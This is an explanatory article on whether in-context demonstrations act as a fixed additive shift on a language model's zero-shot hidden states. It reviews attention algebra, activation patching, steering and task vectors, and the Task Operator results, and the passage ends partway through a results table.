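# Does in-context learning add a fixed shift to a language model's zero-shot hidden states?

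## What the hypothesis says and how it can be tested

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A language model takes in text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example of a model that continues the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" with "Yellow". The two completed pairs are the demonstrations, and "Corn" is the query. If the prompt were only "Corn →", a translation or a plural would be as good a continuation as a colour.

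Demonstrations don't change a model's weights, so they affect its answer only through the values it computes between prompt and answer. One hypothesis is that their effect is roughly to add a fixed vector to the internal state the model would have had without them. If so, a developer could add a stored vector instead of including the demonstrations, which take computing time on every query. Many methods already do this. *HIFICL* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, says these methods all assume that in-context learning is an additive, linear shift, and argues that the real mechanism is nonlinear.

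### The hidden state

Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time. The heads and the MLP compute their outputs from the running vector and add them back to it. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the last token of the prompt has after layer l the vector

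h_l = h_(l-1) + m_l + (a_l1 + a_l2 + ... + a_lJ),

where m_l is the output of the MLP and each a_lj is the output of one of the J attention heads. This running total is the hidden state. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. The prediction comes from the state of the last token, here the final arrow, so most of the research looks there.

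Suppose someone runs a model on "Corn →" twice, once with the demonstrations in front and once without. The arrow's hidden state starts as the same vector both times, apart from position information that some models add at this point. After any layer, the difference between the two runs is the sum of the differences in what the attention heads and MLPs have added so far. Only attention heads can start this difference, because nothing else carries information from one token to another.

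The offset hypothesis could be false even though the model adds the contribution of every head and MLP to the hidden state. Each head and MLP computes its contribution by a nonlinear function of states that the demonstrations may already have altered, so the contributions can differ from query to query in complicated ways.

### From an identity to a hypothesis

Write h_ZS(x) for the zero-shot state, the hidden state for query x when no demonstrations precede it, and h_ICL(x) for the ICL state, the hidden state for the same query at the same layer when demonstrations do. The shift is the difference h_ICL(x) - h_ZS(x). Any two vectors of the same length have a difference, so the equation

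h_ICL(x) = h_ZS(x) + shift(x)

holds for every model, every layer and every query. It would hold just as well if someone put a page of a telephone directory where the demonstrations go. It is an identity, and no experiment could count against it.

In *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision*, Jukić and Šnajder (2024) train a small set of extra weights to absorb the effect of the demonstrations, then write the model's final state as the zero-shot state plus a term for the demonstrations' contribution. An equation like this lets them calculate the shift by subtraction, but it doesn't limit what form the shift can take, so it doesn't imply that the shift is fixed.

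Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, prove that for each input, an attention head's output in the ICL run exactly equals a scaled copy of its output with the demonstrations masked out, plus a vector. They treat it as a separate, empirical question whether the scale and the vector stay nearly the same from one query to the next, so that averages can replace them.

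The offset claim gets its content in the same way, from a restriction on how the shift may vary with the query. From the strongest version to the weakest:

1. The shift is one vector per layer, the same for every query of a task: h_ICL(x) = h_ZS(x) + v. This is a constant shift. In a model whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers, another 4,096 per layer would replace the demonstrations, and measurements on a few queries would predict the state for all the others.
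2. The shift varies, but as a simple function of the query's own zero-shot state. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, look for a matrix W such that W times h_ZS(x) comes close to the shift. They fit it by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. For the same model W has nearly 17 million entries, so it has far more freedom to fit whatever the demonstrations do.
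3. The demonstrations rescale part of what the model computes from the query, and also add a vector. If a single number rescaled the whole hidden state, this would be narrower than a general matrix. Xiong and colleagues, however, give every head in every layer a scale of its own. Nonlinear steps lie in between, so the shift that emerges many layers up need not be a simple function of h_ZS(x) at all.
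4. The shift has no simple form. It exists, as it must, but the only way to find it for a new query is to run the model on the demonstrations.

The literature uses "shift" in more than one sense. *HIFICL* classes both fixed vectors and query-dependent vectors as linear shifts. Two papers can therefore both describe in-context learning as a shift in the hidden state but differ on whether one fixed vector is enough for every query.

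A constant shift moves the whole cloud of hidden states without rotating, stretching or bending it, so the distance between any two queries' states is the same with demonstrations as without.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) report a relevant experiment in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, although they ran it for another purpose and looked at tokens in the middle of the prompt. They gave Qwen3 models a random walk over a hidden grid whose nodes were named after fruits, and asked for the node two steps to the right of a given one. They placed between 0 and 32 demonstrations, built on other grids, before this task. They also trained a probe, a small linear readout, to recover from the hidden states which fruits were neighbours. The probe depends only on the distance between two projected states. Adding a constant vector to every fruit's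 state would not change those distances, so a probe trained with demonstrations would work equally well without them. But such probes failed on the states from runs with no demonstrations, so in that setting at least, part of the change must have differed from fruit to fruit.

### Shared and input-specific components

Hardly anyone expects the shift to be exactly constant, so it helps to have a measure of how constant it is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, supply one. Take the shifts for many queries at one layer and average them. The average is the shared component. Subtract it from each query's shift, and what remains is that query's input-specific component. Define the energy of a set of vectors as their mean squared length. The energies of the two components then add up exactly:

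mean of |shift(x)|² = |shared|² + mean of |input-specific(x)|².

The cross term from squaring the sum vanishes because it contains the mean of the input-specific components, which is zero by construction. The share of the energy in the shared component therefore lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when the shift is the same for every input and 0 when the shifts average to zero. The split is another identity that holds for any data, so only the size of the share is an empirical result.

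In a toy example with two-dimensional hidden states, three queries have shifts (3,0), (3,1) and (3,-1). The shared component is their mean, (3,0), which leaves input-specific components of (0,0), (0,1) and (0,-1). The shifts have squared lengths 9, 10 and 10, which average 9.67. The shared component has squared length 9, so it holds 9/9.67, or 93%, of the energy. Gröger and colleagues also report the average cosine between each shift and the shared component, which is 1 when every shift points the same way. Here it is 0.97, so the shift is close to constant by both measures.

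Now suppose that the later layers use only the second coordinate, which is zero in all three zero-shot states, and that a positive value produces "Green" and a negative one "Yellow". Then the 93% has no effect on the answer, and the other 7% determines it. The rest of the network uses some directions more than others, but squared length weights them all equally. Under a different assumption, the 7% could instead be detail that no later layer uses.

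A milder version of the toy case occurs in practice. In one comparison, Gröger and colleagues trained 18 models on seven behaviours (four traits, such as answering in French, and three simple rules, such as copying the input). They trained once with unrestricted weight updates and once with LoRA, which restricts the form of the update. The shared component held 95% of the unrestricted update's energy, compared with about 90% for LoRA. Yet on its own it preserved less of the unrestricted update's improvement (69% against LoRA's 87% on the traits, and 74% against 91% on the rules).

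The measured shift also reflects differences between the two prompts other than the task, such as their length, their layout and the kind of word that serves as an answer, so a bare query is not always the best baseline. Todd and colleagues also use prompts that pair each input with a random output, which keeps the words and format and removes only the rule.

### Overwriting, adding and removing

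Measuring the shift does not show whether the model's answer depends on it, so researchers edit the hidden state partway through a run and examine the output.

One edit overwrites the state with a state from another run, a form of activation patching. Hendel and colleagues ran models on demonstrations followed by a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the state of the final arrow after a chosen layer. They then ran each model on the real query and an arrow, without demonstrations, and replaced the arrow's state with the saved one. If the model performs the task on the real query, the saved state carried enough information about the task to be called a task vector.

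Overwriting the arrow's hidden state tests the offset hypothesis only indirectly, because it deletes the zero-shot state that an offset is supposed to leave in place. Information about "Corn" then has to reach the answer through attention to the word itself in later layers. The task vector is also a complete hidden state, the zero-shot state for "Plum" plus the shift for "Plum", whereas the hypothesis concerns only the shift.

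Injection, which adds a vector to the zero-shot state, comes closer to the hypothesis because it keeps that state. Todd and colleagues averaged the last-token states from many prompts that demonstrated antonyms. When they added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to runs on single words without demonstrations, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. This vector was also an average state rather than an average shift. The direct test of a constant shift would add the mean shift at its measured length. In their in-context learning experiments, Gröger and colleagues add the mean shift but multiply it by a factor chosen on separate data. This is a looser test because a constant shift fixes the vector's length as well as its direction.

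The choice of measure also matters. Most experiments count correct answers, but a vector can raise that count without doing what the demonstrations do. Kwon and colleagues instead compare the full next-token probability distributions from the ICL run and the run with the added vector. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over queries. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. In their tests of four existing methods, smaller divergence went with higher accuracy, mostly with correlations above 0.6 in size, though a good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other.

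In the third edit, removal, the demonstrations stay in the prompt, and the experimenter subtracts the shared component from the hidden state or replaces the state with one from a run that lacks the task. If performance collapses, the model may have been relying on what was removed, or the edit may have been large enough to push the state outside the range that later layers normally receive. To distinguish these explanations, Gröger and colleagues also subtract a random vector of the same length and check whether subtracting the shared component causes a larger drop.

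Inserting a value into a run without demonstrations tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while removing it from a run with demonstrations tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) draw this distinction in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and use a pair of logic gates to illustrate that neither result implies the other.

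Suppose a model can identify the task either from a vector at the last token or by attending to the demonstrations again in later layers. This is an OR gate. Injecting the vector is enough for the model to perform the task, and removing it does no harm because the other route is still available. If the model needs both the vector and the later attention, it is an AND gate, so removing the vector prevents the model from performing the task and injecting it alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda give backup heads as an example of OR gates in real networks. These heads take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, and in one study they cite, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A removal experiment can therefore understate how much the model normally uses a component.

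Overwriting a hidden state with one saved after layer 12 brings in the results of all 12 layers below it, so success does not show that layer 12 itself did the computation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that success with one component does not rule out that others would have worked equally well.

### Three views of what demonstrations do

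Jukić and Šnajder derive the offset view from a simplified form of attention. In this view, the model adds a term from the demonstrations to its zero-shot computation. In the rescaling view of Xiong and colleagues, the model also scales down the contribution of the query's own tokens, because some of its attention goes to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues propose the selection view, in which the early layers condense the demonstrations into a vector that specifies the task, and the later layers carry out that task on the query.

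These views overlap, because a constant vector can affect different queries differently. Gröger and colleagues give a short proof that, to a first approximation, the effect of a small added vector depends on how sensitive the later layers are at the state it is added to, and that this sensitivity differs between queries. The same vector added at a middle layer may therefore lead to "Yellow" for corn and "Green" for lime, as it would if it selected a computation. After the last layer, however, only the unembedding and, in most models, a final normalisation step remain. A constant vector added just before the unembedding raises the score of "Yellow" by the same amount for every query.

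## The view that demonstrations add an offset

Demonstrations can affect the last token's hidden state only through attention heads, so the case for an offset starts with the formula for a single head. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) simplified this formula in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* and found that the head's output is the sum of two parts, one from the query's own tokens and one from the demonstrations. Jukić and Šnajder work through the same algebra in more detail.

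### From the attention formula to a sum

A head multiplies the hidden state of every token i by two learned matrices, which gives a key k_i and a value v_i. It multiplies the last token's state by a third matrix, which gives a vector q. The literature calls q a query too, but it is a vector inside one head, whereas the query x is the input that the model has to answer. The head takes the dot product of q with each key, divides by a constant (√d, where d is the length of the key), and applies the softmax, which turns the results into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

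output = Σ_i softmax_i(k_i · q / √d) v_i.

Dai and colleagues drop the softmax and the constant, which leaves what the field calls linear attention:

output ≈ Σ_i (k_i · q) v_i.

Each token's contribution now depends only on its own key and value and on q. With the softmax in place this was not so, because every weight had a sum over all the tokens in its denominator, and extra tokens therefore changed the weights of the old ones. Without it, the sum separates into the tokens of the query and the tokens of the demonstrations:

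output ≈ Σ_(query tokens) (k_i · q) v_i + Σ_(demonstration tokens) (k_i · q) v_i.

The last step is to rewrite (k_i · q) v_i as a matrix times q. The matrix is v_i k_iᵀ, whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number of v_i times the c-th number of k_i. Adding up these matrices over the query's tokens gives W_ZS, and adding them up over the demonstrations' tokens gives ΔW_ICL, so

output ≈ W_ZS q + ΔW_ICL q.

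Without demonstrations ΔW_ICL is zero and only the zero-shot output W_ZS q remains. With them, the head adds ΔW_ICL q.

This shift is additive but not constant, because it is the product of ΔW_ICL and q, and q varies with the query. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the keys and values of the demonstrations don't depend on the query that follows. ΔW_ICL is therefore the same for every query, apart from the effects of position. If two demonstration tokens have keys (1,0) and (0,1) and values (4,0) and (0,2), the shift is (4,0) when q is (1,0) and (0,2) when q is (0,1). These two shifts are at right angles. The derivation supports a shift that is linear in q, which would be roughly constant only if q hardly changed from one query to the next.

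That assumption holds exactly in the first layer, because the last token is the same arrow whatever word comes before it, so its q is the same too. In later layers the arrow's state also holds information about that word, such as "Corn" or "Lime", so q can differ. A nearly constant shift could still plausibly arise if the heads that pick up the task respond mainly to the arrow and the layout of the prompt, because their q vectors, and therefore their shifts, would be similar for all queries.

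The derivation also leaves out much of the transformer. Jukić and Šnajder point out that it omits the MLPs, the activation functions and the running sum that connects the layers. It omits normalisation too, which rescales the hidden state before each head and MLP. From the second layer on, the query's tokens have already attended to the demonstrations, so their keys and values have changed, and the term W_ZS q no longer equals what the head would have produced without demonstrations. Dai and colleagues describe linear attention as a relaxed form for qualitative analysis and write that standard attention may work in a more complex way.

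With the softmax restored, the head's output is a weighted average of a query term and a demonstration term. *In-context Vectors* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) writes it as αh(query) + (1 − α)h(demonstrations), where α is the share of attention that stays on the query's tokens. Multiplying by α scales down the query term, which is the effect the rescaling view emphasises, but the paper describes the overall effect as a shift.

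### Is the added term a gradient step?

Dai and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the same algebra, that in-context learning is finetuning that happens during the forward pass and leaves the stored weights unchanged. Gradient descent moves a model's weights in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. For a single linear layer with weights W_0, the update is a sum over those examples, ΔW = Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ, where x_i is the input and e_i is an error signal computed from the gradient of the loss. ΔW_ICL has the same form, with the values v_i in place of the error signals and the keys k_i in place of the inputs. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret the demonstrations as training examples and the values as "meta-gradients".

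They tested this reading on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification datasets. They compared in-context learning with finetuning designed to resemble it. The finetuning made one pass through the same examples in the same order and updated only the matrices that produce keys and values. In-context learning correctly classified most of the inputs that the zero-shot model got wrong and finetuning got right: 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger.

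Accuracy alone would produce part of that overlap. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, the smaller model answered 92.7% correctly with demonstrations, so it would get most of almost any subset right. Accuracy can't explain all of the overlap, because on the five-label version the overlap was 67% and the accuracy only 45%. But the two procedures had very different effects, since finetuning raised the smaller model's accuracy on SST-2 from 70.5% to 73.9%, while demonstrations raised it to 92.7%.

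The internal comparison was weaker. For each input, Dai and colleagues measured how finetuning and demonstrations each changed the output of the attention layers, then computed the cosine between the two changes. It averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, against roughly zero for random changes. The two changes are therefore more similar than random ones, but a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, and only 4% of the squared length of one change lies along the other.

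The algebra contains no loss function, so it can't show whether attending to demonstrations amounts to gradient descent. In gradient descent, e_i depends on the error in the current output and shrinks with it. The value v_i is the token's hidden state times a fixed matrix, and the derivation doesn't require it to point in a direction that would reduce error on the demonstrations. Any text placed before the query, even text with no task in it, would produce a matrix of the same form. Dai and colleagues cite work by others showing that the weights of small transformers with linear attention can be constructed to carry out gradient descent on regression problems. That work doesn't establish whether a model trained on ordinary text does the same. Liu and colleagues, who cite the gradient-descent reading, still call the mechanism behind complex language tasks "mysterious".

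As further support, Dai and colleagues added a term to attention by analogy with momentum, a standard refinement of gradient descent. This raised a 350-million-parameter model's average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. The result adds little support, because an analogy that is only loosely true can still lead to a useful design. The offset hypothesis doesn't depend on whether ΔW_ICL resembles a gradient step. In either case, the head adds the term ΔW_ICL q, which varies with q.

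### Methods that store the shift

A stored offset would save a good deal of computing. Jukić and Šnajder found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 120 times as long to process a query with 16 demonstrations as the query alone.

Liu and colleagues built In-Context Vectors, one of the methods that store a vector. Their demonstrations are pairs, such as an offensive sentence x and an inoffensive paraphrase y. They run the model on x alone and on y alone, save the last token's state at every layer, and subtract one from the other. They take the first principal direction of these differences, which is the unit vector along which the squared differences are largest on average. For a new input, they multiply this vector by a strength λ, add it to the state of every token at every layer, and rescale each state to its original length.

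With five pairs, the method changed the models' style more than the same pairs did in a prompt. A classifier judged 79.8% of Falcon-7B's paraphrases of offensive sentences to be toxic when the model had no demonstrations, 73.1% with demonstrations in the prompt and 34.8% with the vector. Llama-7B produced formal paraphrases of informal sentences 33.0% of the time with demonstrations in the prompt and 48.3% with the vector. Subtracting a vector tended to reverse its effect, turning praise into complaint. As λ grew, the paraphrases kept less of the original meaning.

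These results show that a fixed direction can control style in models that are now old and small, but they are poor evidence about what demonstrations do. The model never processes the demonstrations and the query in one prompt, so h(y) − h(x) is the difference between an answer and an input, not the shift that the hypothesis describes. The vector also cuts toxicity by 45 points, while the demonstrations cut it by 7, so it does not reproduce their effect.

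The vector's effect also depended on the layer. Adding it only at the last layer reduced toxicity to 38.4%, nearly as low as when Liu and colleagues added it at every layer. Adding it only at the first or a middle layer had almost no effect. A fixed vector added at the last layer favours the same words for every input, which may be most of what is needed to avoid offensive words but would not be enough for translation.

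Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave the model more freedom. They run it on each demonstration separately and record the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP at the last token of every layer. The averages over the demonstrations, ā_l and m̄_l, form a "context vector". When the model processes a query, they mix these averages with the outputs a_l and m_l that it computes from the query itself:

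h_l = h_(l-1) + (λ_a ā_l + β_a a_l) + (λ_m m̄_l + β_m m_l).

Each layer has its own two λs and two βs, which makes 128 numbers for the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B. When the λs are 0 and the βs are 1, the model runs as it would zero-shot. Pure addition would change only the λs, but Li and colleagues fit both the λs and the βs by gradient descent on the labelled demonstrations.

On nine text-classification tasks, Llama-2-7B averaged 58.1% zero-shot, 76.4% with demonstrations in the prompt and 75.1% with this method. In the same comparison, In-Context Vectors reached 64.4% and the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues reached 66.2%. Jukić and Šnajder also found that In-Context Vectors scored lower than ordinary in-context learning on all nine of their tasks, though mostly by less than three points.

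In one control experiment, Li and colleagues only added the context vector, with a positive weight, and left the model's own outputs at full strength. Accuracy fell to 63.6%, which is 5.5 points above zero-shot, while the full method gains 17 points. This variant also ruled out negative weights, so the rest of the full method's gain can't all be attributed to rescaling. Li and colleagues conjecture that the method needs to be able both to remove information and to scale each part separately.

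In the other experiment, they paired the demonstration inputs with random labels. When they built the context vector from these pairs but fitted the 128 numbers on correctly labeled ones, accuracy hardly changed, at 74.4%. When they fitted the numbers on randomly labeled pairs, accuracy dropped to 46.9%, below the zero-shot level. So the averaged vector didn't need to contain the rule that connects inputs to labels. The fitted numbers could supply information about the rule, and the rest had to come from what the model had already learned about, say, sentiment or news topics.

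The method also helped the model tell subjective from objective sentences, a task where demonstrations barely helped. The model scored 51.4% zero-shot, 52.6% with demonstrations, and 73.8% with the method.

Jukić and Šnajder's method, WILDA, moves further from a fixed vector. They run one copy of the model, the teacher, with the demonstrations in the prompt. A second copy, the student, gets only the query but has an adapter, a small set of trainable weights equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of the model's parameters. They train the adapter on 100 unlabelled queries to make the student's next-token probabilities match the teacher's. They estimate that the processing time saved makes up for the training after about 2,100 queries.

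The student did better than its teacher. The teacher, Llama 3 with 16 demonstrations, scored 93.5% on SST-2 and 75.1% on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The student trained with WILDA's best fixed-demonstration variant, which reshuffles the demonstrations between rounds of training, scored 96.1% and 86.0%. Jukić and Šnajder attribute the gain to the student's tendency to treat similar inputs alike, which corrects some of the teacher's mistakes.

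The student's final state equals the zero-shot state plus a shift only because the shift is defined as the difference between them. This shift can vary from query to query because the adapter changes weights inside the network. WILDA is good evidence that a model can keep the benefit of demonstrations without having them in the prompt, but it would be equally good evidence of this if the shift were nothing like an offset. In these comparisons, the methods that came closest to in-context learning or outperformed it added more than a fixed vector.

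### Vector arithmetic in the later layers

Older work on word vectors gives the offset view better support. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that in word2vec, a method that assigns one fixed vector to each word, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adding the result to the vector for "king" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". One offset thus represents a relation, and the answer still depends on the word it is added to.

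Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the same thing inside language models. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, a prompt with one example of a country and its capital, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. They then applied the unembedding to the last token's state after each layer, as if that layer were the last. The top word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18. It switched to "Warsaw" when the MLP of layer 19 added its output, and stayed there through the remaining layers.

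They then used that MLP output, a single vector from one prompt, in prompts that had nothing to do with capital cities. Each new prompt repeated a string such as "table mug free China" and stopped just before the last "China", which the model would normally predict next. When they replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the correct capital city rose on average from about 10th place to 3rd among the possible next words, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalizing a word's first letter put the right answer first in 53.5% of cases, and a vector for the past tense did so in 7.8%.

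It may seem odd that one vector can produce "Beijing" from "China" and "Warsaw" from "Poland". An example with invented scores shows how this can happen even if no further computation takes place:

| | Poland | Warsaw | China | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the state for "Poland" | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Scores from the state for "China" | 4 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Added by the offset | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
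| "Poland" with the offset | 10 | **12** | 4 | 7 |
| "China" with the offset | 4 | 7 | 10 | **12** |

The offset raises the score of every capital by the same amount. The state for "Poland" already gave Warsaw a higher score than Beijing, so the model answers Warsaw. The offset determines the kind of answer, and the query's own state determines which answer of that kind the model gives. This is the most persuasive version of the view because it explains how a constant vector can lead to a different, correct answer for each query.

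This view also implies that raising all the capitals together won't help if the model doesn't already associate a country with its capital. Merullo and colleagues found that their vector had no real effect for about 37% of countries, and they suggest this explanation for countries that appear rarely in the training text. In some other cases, the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

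The evidence is limited in scope. In GPT-J, a larger model, it was strong for capitalising words but weaker for naming countries' capitals and forming the past tense. Merullo and colleagues also examined six further relations and did not find the mechanism in those where several inputs share an answer or one input has several answers. Models also seem to use the mechanism only when they have to recall the answer from training. When the answer was already in the prompt, they could mostly do without the later MLPs. On questions about the colour of an object, removing 24 of these MLPs from BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 73%, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise the word, but by only 17% when it could copy the word unchanged.

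Also, Merullo and colleagues moved the output of an MLP from run to run, not the whole shift. Their result therefore shows that a fixed vector in the later layers can carry a relation, but not that the total effect of the demonstrations is such a vector.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) notes that a model's hidden state for "boat" encodes the word's spelling, grammar and rhymes as well as its meaning. It argues that word2vec-style arithmetic works only within the part of the state that encodes meaning. If so, a fixed offset could accurately describe the shift along the directions that matter to a task, even if the shift along other directions varies from query to query.

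### A direct test on Llama-3-8B

In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (May 2026) tested something very close to the hypothesis as stated. They had built a mathematical model of memory in which the context first narrows the set of stored items and the query then selects one. They reduced this theory to a sum to see whether a language model behaves similarly.

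They computed the shared component of the shift in Llama-3-8B:

c̄ = mean of [h_ICL(x) − h_ZS(x)].

They then gave each possible next token w the score

score(w) = u_w · h_ZS(x) + λ u_w · c̄,

where u_w is the row of the unembedding that belongs to w. The only link between the demonstrations and the answer is the constant vector c̄. Because the scores come straight from the unembedding, no later layer can turn c̄ into something that depends on the query.

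Choraria and colleagues tried many values of λ, took c̄ and h_ZS(x) from different layers, and used one or four demonstrations. On SST-2, the best combination reached about 86%, compared with about 95% for the model with demonstrations in its prompt. They call this arguably their strongest result and conclude that the sum captures the vast majority of the predictive power of in-context learning.

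The figure is optimistic because it is the best from a large grid, and Choraria and colleagues do not describe a separate set of queries for choosing the combination. The grid also includes combinations that the hypothesis does not allow, since the hypothesis requires that λ = 1 and that the shift and the zero-shot state come from the same layer.

A bigger difficulty lies in the task. With only two labels, the model's choice depends on the difference between their scores:

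score(positive) − score(negative) = (u_pos − u_neg) · h_ZS(x) + λ(u_pos − u_neg) · c̄.

The term with c̄ is the same number for every review, so only the zero-shot state distinguishes one review from another. The demonstrations can only move the threshold above which the model answers "positive".

Moving a threshold can still improve accuracy a lot. For example, a model that leans towards "positive" might have zero-shot differences of 5 and 4 for two good reviews and 2 and 1 for two bad ones. It would call all four positive and get half of them right. Subtracting 3 from each difference would make all four answers correct, although the offset contains no information about any review. If one of the bad reviews had a difference of 6, no offset could put it below both good ones.

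The best accuracy on SST-2 therefore mainly measures how well the zero-shot state already sorts the reviews. Jukić and Šnajder got 79.1% from Llama 3 on SST-2 with no demonstrations. Their prompt was different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but 79% seems a more sensible baseline than zero. From that baseline, an accuracy of 86% is a little under half of the way to 95%.

Being free to choose λ weakens the test further, because any vector that moves the threshold between the two labels in the right direction can do as well as c̄ once λ has the right size. If the labels also compete with the rest of the vocabulary, the vector has to raise both of them above all other words. This is harder, but the required change is still the same for every review. Two-label sentiment tests can show that demonstrations help a model use the expected words and correct a bias between them, but they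 provide much weaker evidence that a constant vector carries a rule.

In tasks with more labels, the zero-shot state has to rank more options. Choraria and colleagues also used AG News, with four news topics, and TREC, with six question types. Accuracy was much lower on both, although the sum still recovered what they call a decent chunk of the performance with demonstrations. They point out that the model also did worse with demonstrations in the prompt, and that a larger set of labels makes the choice harder. The drop therefore doesn't refute the offset view, but the 86% figure doesn't hold for these tasks. Across the datasets, average shifts from layer 20 onwards, out of 32, worked consistently.

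A separate measurement that doesn't use the sum also fits the table of capitals. Choraria and colleagues applied the unembedding to the states at each layer and estimated how many tokens had a substantial share of the probability. The probability stayed spread over many tokens without demonstrations, but with them it narrowed in the later layers to roughly the set of labels. A constant vector added near the output can have this effect by raising the scores of a few label words for every query. The measurement gives little information about how the model then chooses among the labels.

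Their last experiment used facts instead of labels. The queries were incomplete sentences such as "the capital of France is", and the zero-shot state came from the last layer. They computed one average shift from demonstrations with correct facts and another from demonstrations with deliberately wrong ones. They took each shift from every layer in turn and tried three values of λ. The shift from correct demonstrations raised the probability of the right answer, and the shift from wrong ones moved probability towards competing answers. So the vector's direction matters, which the SST-2 result alone could not establish. But "the capital of France is" already states the relation, and a capable model can complete it without demonstrations. The offset would also have to supply the relation if the prompt were just "France →".

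## The view that demonstrations rescale as well as add

The linear-attention derivation leaves out the softmax, so it doesn't account for how attention to the demonstrations scales down the query's contribution to a head's output. Xiong and colleagues keep the softmax and derive an exact formula with both the scaling and the added term. They use it to build a method that comes much closer to in-context learning than earlier stored vectors did.

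### The exact formula for one head

Take one head at the last token of a prompt with demonstrations. Write e_i for the exponential of the head's score for token i, Z for the sum of the e_i over all tokens, and Z' for the sum over the tokens outside the demonstrations. The softmax gives token i the weight e_i/Z, so the head's output is

u = Σ_(all tokens) (e_i / Z) v_i.

Now split the sum into the demonstration tokens and the rest, and multiply and divide the rest by Z':

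u = (Z'/Z) Σ_(other tokens) (e_i / Z') v_i + Σ_(demonstration tokens) (e_i / Z) v_i.

The sum over the other tokens is what the head would output if it could not attend to the demonstrations and divided its attention among the remaining tokens in the same proportions. This is the context-masked output, u'. The factor in front of it, w = Z'/Z, is the share of attention left on tokens outside the demonstrations. The sum over the demonstration tokens, b, is what the head reads from the demonstrations. So

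u = w u' + b.

The formula involves no approximation and holds for any pattern of attention.

For example, suppose the query is "Corn" and the e_i are 3 for "Corn", 1 for the arrow, and 4 and 8 for two demonstration tokens. Their values, in the same order, are (4,0), (0,4), (0,4) and (2,2). Then w = 4/16 = 0.25, u' = (3,1) and b = (1,2), so the head outputs 0.25 × (3,1) + (1,2) = (1.75, 2.25). The demonstrations have moved the output by (−1.25, 1.25) from u'.

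For the query "Lime", keep every score the same but let the value of the word be (0,4). Nothing has happened to w or b. But u' is now (0,4), the output is (1,3), and the demonstrations have moved it by (1,−1), which is the opposite direction. Subtracting u' from both sides of the formula gives the reason:

u − u' = b − (1 − w) u'.

The change contains a negative copy of the query's own output. So even if w and b turn out to be the same for every query, the shift is constant only if w is 1 or u' is also the same for every query. As w approaches 0, the head's output approaches b and keeps almost nothing from the query.

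The example held w and b fixed, but in a real model both can vary with the query, because they depend on the head's scores, which depend on the last token's vector q.

Also, u' is not generally the zero-shot output. Like W_ZS q in the linear version, it equals that output in the first layer, but in later layers it does so only where the demonstrations have not already changed the query's states. Unlike the offset hypothesis, the formula therefore doesn't start from h_ZS(x).

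### Replaying the average scale and vector

Xiong and colleagues call their method the Task Operator. They put the same eight demonstrations in front of 32 different queries, without using the queries' answers. They record w and b for every head in every layer and average each over the 32 prompts. To answer a new query without demonstrations, they multiply each head's output by its average w and add its average b.

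They do this at every token. The prompt has a fixed template, with "Input:" before the query and "Output:" after it, and each template token gets its own averages. The query tokens share one set of averages, and the generated tokens share another.

Editing every layer largely solves the problem that u' isn't the zero-shot output. If w and b were exactly right for each token of a query, the first layer would produce the same states as in the ICL run, the second layer would start from those states, and so on through the last layer. In principle, then, the error comes from using averages for w and b.

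The tests covered four models (Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion) and eight tasks. Two tasks use single words: translating from English to French, and forming plurals. Three use strings of 5 to 12 letters, which the model has to capitalise, reverse or strip of duplicates. The other three are sets of reasoning questions: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). For Qwen3-8B the accuracies, in per cent, were:

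| Task | Zero-shot | Task vector | Function vector | Task Operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
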